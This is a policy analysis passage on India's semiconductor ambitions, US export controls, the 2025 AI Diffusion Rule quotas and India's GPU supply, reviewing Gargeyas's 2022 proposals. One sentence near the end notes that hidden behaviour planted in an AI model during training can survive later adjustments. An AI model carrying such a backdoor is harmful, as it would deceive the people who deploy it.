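One approved plant fits Gargeyas's proposal. Foxconn and the Indian company HCL plan a factory near Jewar, in Uttar Pradesh, for chips that drive the displays of phones, laptops and cars, according to Firoz (2026), in *India's chip push*. Other Taiwanese companies have held back for reasons including slow administration, complex labour laws, tariffs on components, poor infrastructure and a lack of experienced engineers, according to Global Taiwan Institute (2024). India is known for its chip designers, but running a production line requires different skills. CG Semi sent its machine operators to Malaysia for training, according to Prokerala's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026).

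India has much chip design activity but few products so far. Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026) reports that by April 2026, 75 Indian institutions had sent 211 finished designs for manufacture, and that seven chips had been successfully fabricated, some on processes as advanced as 12 nanometres. The government has also approved funding for 24 design projects by start-ups and other small companies, which are still working towards prototypes. Foreign companies had been opening design offices in India long before Gargeyas wrote, so the continued growth of that work is weak evidence for or against his proposal.

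### The European Union

Gargeyas wanted chips to be a central subject of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers from both sides. He hoped it would increase India's electronics exports and open European markets to them. (He dated the council to 2021, but the press release he cited is from April 2022.) Chips did become one of its subjects, and in November 2023 India and the European Commission signed a memorandum on sharing supply-chain information and cooperating on research and skills. The memorandum did not commit either side to paying for a chip plant.

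European companies have done more than the council. In May 2026 ASML agreed to supply technology for Tata's fab at Dholera, according to TrendForce.

### Did the export controls create these openings?

For the most part, the US export controls did not create openings for India's chip industry. India launched its subsidies ten months before the October 2022 rules, after the pandemic had left manufacturers short of chips. The rules restricted China's access to advanced chips and tools, while India is preparing to make older chips and package ordinary ones. A carmaker could buy 90-nanometre chips from a Chinese fab without breaking any American rule, so the controls gave it no direct reason to look for an Indian supplier.

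Micron's Indian plant is a possible exception. The company announced it in June 2023, a month after Beijing's retaliation. But that month it also said it would invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its packaging plant in Xi'an, so it was not pulling out of China. The subsidy is a simpler explanation. Micron agreed to pay up to $825 million of the Indian plant's $2.75 billion cost, or 30 per cent, and Indian governments agreed to pay the rest.

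Several Indian states offered more generous top-ups than Gujarat and attracted less investment, so subsidies don't explain everything. Bhandari credits Gujarat's success to its early chip policy, the large site at Dholera, quick execution and the suppliers that followed Micron. He also cites World Bank data that put India among the six economies that gained most from US trade policy as companies moved their supply chains. That policy consisted largely of tariffs on Chinese goods, which give companies a reason to leave China even if they make nothing that BIS controls.

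The influence of the controls is easier to see in a recent agreement between Tata and Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and belongs to China's Wingtech. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 and in September 2025 extended such listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, a rule it suspended that November. Within days of the extension, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's Chinese packaging plant, and carmakers began to run short of its chips. Tata and Nexperia are preparing to make Nexperia's MOSFETs, a type of electronic switch, at Dholera, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). The announcement gives no motive, and Nexperia already has wafer fabs in Europe, but the dispute gave it good reason to want more production outside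 China.

### Competition from China in older chips

The controls may also have made India's position harder. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced tools could still buy most older ones, and they had state money to spend. That may have led them to invest more in trailing-edge chips, the kind Tata plans to make. A 90-nanometre chip from Dholera will compete largely on price with chips from fabs that recovered their building costs years ago and from Chinese fabs with state support. Powerchip already faces competition from Nexchip, a Chinese chipmaker it helped to found.

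India can't easily move into higher-value chip work because American companies own most of the valuable designs and the software for making new ones. Bhandari suggests that Indian firms look for products that no country dominates yet, such as new medical diagnostic devices, and own the designs. That could take a decade or more, and it would not provide enough orders to fill a fab that opens in 2028.

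Supporters of the fab can reply that some customers will pay more for a supplier outside China, as Nexperia's experience suggests. The American tariff on Chinese chips, 50 per cent since January 2025, helps Indian exports to the United States. Powerchip says that fabs normally start with older processes and add newer ones gradually, so the first products need not be the most profitable.

This case is reasonable, but it depends on orders that Tata has not announced. Its agreement with Nexperia covers preparations for production, and its agreement with the Indian chip designer L&T Semiconductor covers a "joint exploration". Suppliers have gone further. Fujifilm, for example, plans to invest about 7 billion rupees (roughly $70 million) in a materials plant at Dholera. The subsidies pay for building the fab, but Tata will need enough customers to cover its running costs once it opens. At full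 capacity, Tata would have to sell 50,000 wafers' worth of chips every month.

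## How could the controls limit India's own access to chips?

Washington aimed its controls at China, but Gargeyas wrote in his 2022 brief that unilateral controls by a chip power such as the United States can also "hamper the chances of other countries accessing critical materials and equipment". He contrasted them with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which several dozen governments agree on a common list of sensitive goods, including more than 150 semiconductor products. India joined Wassenaar in 2017 and has a say in that list, but not in the rules that BIS writes alone.

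Gargeyas used the 2022 sanctions on Russia to show how far such a rule can reach. A company anywhere in the world needed a licence from the American government before selling Russia chips made with American technology, and BIS refused by default. He concluded that a firm could not export these goods even if it had designed and produced them in its own country. He was vague about the threshold, writing in one sentence of goods made "exclusively" with American technology and in the next of goods that used it "in any way", when the actual threshold lay between the two.

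Gargeyas does not apply the example to India, but if Washington restricted chip sales to India, Indian buyers could not simply turn to Taiwan or South Korea, because the fabs there also use American tools. He suggests closer ties with Washington and open technology as ways to reduce the risk.

### Closer ties with Washington

The closer ties were to come through the US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). President Biden and Prime Minister Modi announced it in May 2022, and their national security councils led it. In a column for The Quint that year, *For India-US Partnership on New Tech, China Is One of Many Challenges*, Gargeyas was at first cautious. He thought iCET looked like an extension of existing cooperation and asked which policies would give it practical effect. He wanted it to focus on researcher exchanges, fellowships and joint research funding. The column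 doesn't mention export controls.

He was more hopeful after iCET's first formal meeting in January 2023. He wrote in South Asian Voices that iCET would help India "bypass the export control restrictions", but did not explain which restrictions or how. Much of the article is about defence, so he may have been thinking of military technology. India needed no licence for AI chips at the time. "Bypass" was also too strong, because iCET was a framework for talks and could not itself lift a licence requirement.

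India already had fairly good standing under the American rules, because in 2018 BIS had moved it into a group of close partners that can receive many controlled goods without individual licences. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, judged that the initiative was delivering results. One of their examples was the defence chip fab planned with the US Space Force, which they said was in a field that would have been closed to India a few years before. But they conceded that nobody can separate iCET's effect on export controls from that of two decades of earlier diplomacy.

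Licensing changed clearly in January 2025, when BIS removed three Indian nuclear institutions from the Entity List. The same week, it published a rule capping India's purchases of AI chips. A month later, Trump and Modi replaced iCET with an initiative called TRUST and promised a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India, but the caps stayed in place.

### Open technology

Gargeyas's other remedy was to reduce the number of things for which India needs a foreign company's permission. He began with the instruction set, the list of commands that a processor can carry out. Most phones use one that belongs to the British company Arm, which charges for licences, while RISC-V is free for anyone to build on. The Indian government had launched a RISC-V programme in April 2022, with the aim of producing commercial chips by the end of 2023. (Gargeyas described RISC-V as part of an older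 project called OpenRISC, but the two are separate.)

He also wanted India to promote open technical standards, which small companies could adopt without paying royalties, and to help fund open EDA software. The case for open EDA software has grown since he wrote, because in 2025 Washington cut China off from the leading commercial programs for about five weeks. Each remedy would remove one dependence and leave others:

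| Remedy | What an Indian company could do without | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V | A licence from Arm | A circuit design, EDA software and a fab |
| Open standards | Royalties to the owners of closed standards | The machines and materials that the standards describe |
| Open EDA software | A licence from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens | A fab and its technical data |

Open EDA software is most useful for simple chips. Gargeyas cited Google's work with the American chipmaker SkyWater on 130- and 90-nanometre processes. Tata plans to start at 90 nanometres at its Dholera fab, so designers could use open tools for chips made there if Tata and Powerchip published the technical data.

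These remedies help much less for AI chips. If an Indian start-up designed a powerful AI processor based on RISC-V, it would have to order the chip from a fab that runs on American tools, so the chip would fall under American controls however open its design was. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that fabs must presume certain advanced chips to be controlled AI chips when BIS has not cleared the designer. A rule of November 2026 leaves fabs fewer ways to prove otherwise.

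### The caps of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was the first direct test of Gargeyas's warning. BIS required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere and sorted countries into three groups. It exempted 18 close allies' companies from most of the limits and kept its presumption of denial for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. All other countries, including India, received a quota. Japan and Australia were among the 18 allies, so India was the only member of the Quad with a quota.

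The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, according to the text of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. BIS had used the same measure to set its threshold of 4,800 for a single chip. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, gives Nvidia's H100 a score of 15,840, so the quota would have covered about 50,000 of them (790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900). BIS would normally approve licences until the quota was reached and refuse them afterwards. Newer chips would have used up the quota faster. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.2 times the processing power of an H100, so India could have bought fewer than 23,000 of them.

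Indian companies could have obtained many more chips by other routes, however, as Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, pointed out for Takshashila. The most important was an authorisation for individual data-centre companies, each with its own limit:

| Route | Limit (processing performance) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| India's quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
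| The quota with assurances from the Indian government | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One authorised company, by the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One authorised company, by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One authorised company, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for authorised companies would not have counted against the national quota. Three such companies could together have run nearly a million H100s in India. Large American cloud companies could also have placed up to 7 per cent of their total computing power there. Even the head of India's semiconductor association misread the rule in India Sea Trade News' *US tightens chip exports*, treating the limits for one company as limits for the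 whole country.

Getting the authorisation would have been harder. A company had to meet US government cybersecurity standards and end its supply chain's dependence on China, and BIS could ask the Indian government for promises before agreeing. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that Washington would approve an Indian company without such promises. They also warned that data centres built on these terms would make it costly for India to leave the American system later.

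The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS dropped the rule for every country, so the withdrawal is not evidence that closer ties with Washington won India an exception. In the same announcement, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, which made the main alternative to American AI chips riskier to buy.

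### India under the current rules

BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule only in November 2026, in the same rule that restricts China's use of overseas data centres. The new rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw an unusually high risk of diversion. Officials will decide case by case, considering how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips*. Shipments to American companies in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

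India is not on that list or in the older groups of countries for which exporters need a licence. An Indian company can therefore buy Nvidia's best chips without one, provided it does not pass them on or rent them out in ways that BIS restricts. A Chinese-owned company in India needs a licence, as BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The new rule also affects Indian data centres with customers from China, Russia or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre provides these customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s, its suppliers need a licence to send it more chips.

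India's freedom to buy chips depends on a decision that BIS can reverse. Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS scrapped the diffusion rule, it kept the provision that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad for any destination. An advanced chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Mumbai is already subject to American rules, although it currently needs no licence. BIS would only have to add India to a list to require one, as it did with the other five countries. This is close to the danger that Gargeyas described in 2022, but so far it has not deprived India of any chips.

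### How many chips India has

The government buys access to computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024. The mission's budget was 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), including 45.7 billion rupees for compute. It set out to provide 10,000 GPUs and had assembled about 38,000 by late 2025, according to Bhandari's *Build, Not Buy* (2026). Announced totals can be much higher than the number of working GPUs. By June 2025, cloud companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

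If all 38,000 chips were H100s that had arrived since the start of 2025, they would have used up three-quarters of India's basic quota before private companies bought anything for themselves. The diffusion rule could have caused India real trouble by 2027 if Washington had been slow to authorise companies. The stock is still tiny by world standards. Even if all the chips were H100s, they would have less than 0.2 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

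Since Washington has not limited India's purchases, the main constraints have been domestic. Pranay Kotasthane, who has written with Gargeyas on Taiwan, describes several in a Takshashila brief, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026). Electricity regulation holds back new supply, data centres need more cooling in India's heat, and builders face delays over land and construction. He puts the country's total data-centre capacity at 1.5 gigawatts. The diffusion rule would have allowed one company 320,000 H100s, which at about 1.4 kilowatts each would have used almost a third of that capacity.

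*An AI Hardware Ecosystem in India: A SWOT Analysis*, which Gargeyas wrote with Samparna Tripathy and Anup Rajput while at the Takshashila Institution, covers India's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in AI hardware. In his 2022 brief, he stressed two weaknesses, India's negligible share of the chip market and the cost to its start-ups of licensed standards and designs. He suggested that a Quad country might build a fab for AI chips, but did not discuss how India should get them from abroad in the meantime. Bhandari finds the opposite problem in most of the government's recent policy papers, which treat compute only as something to buy.

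### Alignment or more suppliers

Kotasthane is more doubtful than Gargeyas was in 2023 that close ties with Washington will be enough to secure India's access to chips. He argues that India would lose if China dominated AI, but also gains nothing from having that access depend on the mood of the American administration. He reasons that India benefits from competition among suppliers because it builds services with chips and models bought from abroad, and a supplier without rivals has little reason to offer reliable terms. He therefore advises India to be cautious about endorsing the American controls.

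Gargeyas does not want India to buy Huawei's chips, which he considers a security risk. He does value China's open AI models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, because Indian companies can adapt them and run them on American hardware. He would keep these models out of defence and intelligence work, since hidden behaviour planted during training can survive later adjustments.

His argument is weaker on whether India should want Nvidia to sell to China. By his own account, India gets open Chinese models whether their developers use American or Chinese chips, so his case rests on the claim that losing the Chinese market would weaken Nvidia and make it a less dependable supplier. There is little sign of this so far, with American companies' share of world chip sales at its highest since 1984. He also doesn't consider that India might have to compete with Chinese buyers for chips when supply is short.

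Kotasthane's most practical proposal is for India to fund open software that lets AI programs run on any company's processors. Most AI programs now depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The proposal applies Gargeyas's idea of open technology to CUDA, which matters more for AI than Arm's licences do, and it would cost far less than a fab. But Nvidia's main rivals, such as AMD and Google, are also American, so India would rely less on Nvidia but would still be just as dependent on the US government.

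That is a good argument for the opposing view, that India best secures its supply by aligning with the United States. Sahu and Rao thought the diffusion rule generously rewarded alignment, since a government agreement could double India's quota. They wanted Delhi to seek authorisations for strategic AI projects and negotiate further access through iCET and the Quad. The November 2026 rule gives this view some support, because officials will consider a country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, and India can improve both.

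However, aligning with the US has not reliably protected countries from the controls. The US imposed a cap on India in January 2025 despite two and a half years of iCET. Singapore joined the Pax Silica coalition before India did, but BIS still put it on the November list. Kotasthane nevertheless wants India to use its membership to negotiate guaranteed access to computing power, because membership alone does not entitle it to a set number of chips or a set price.
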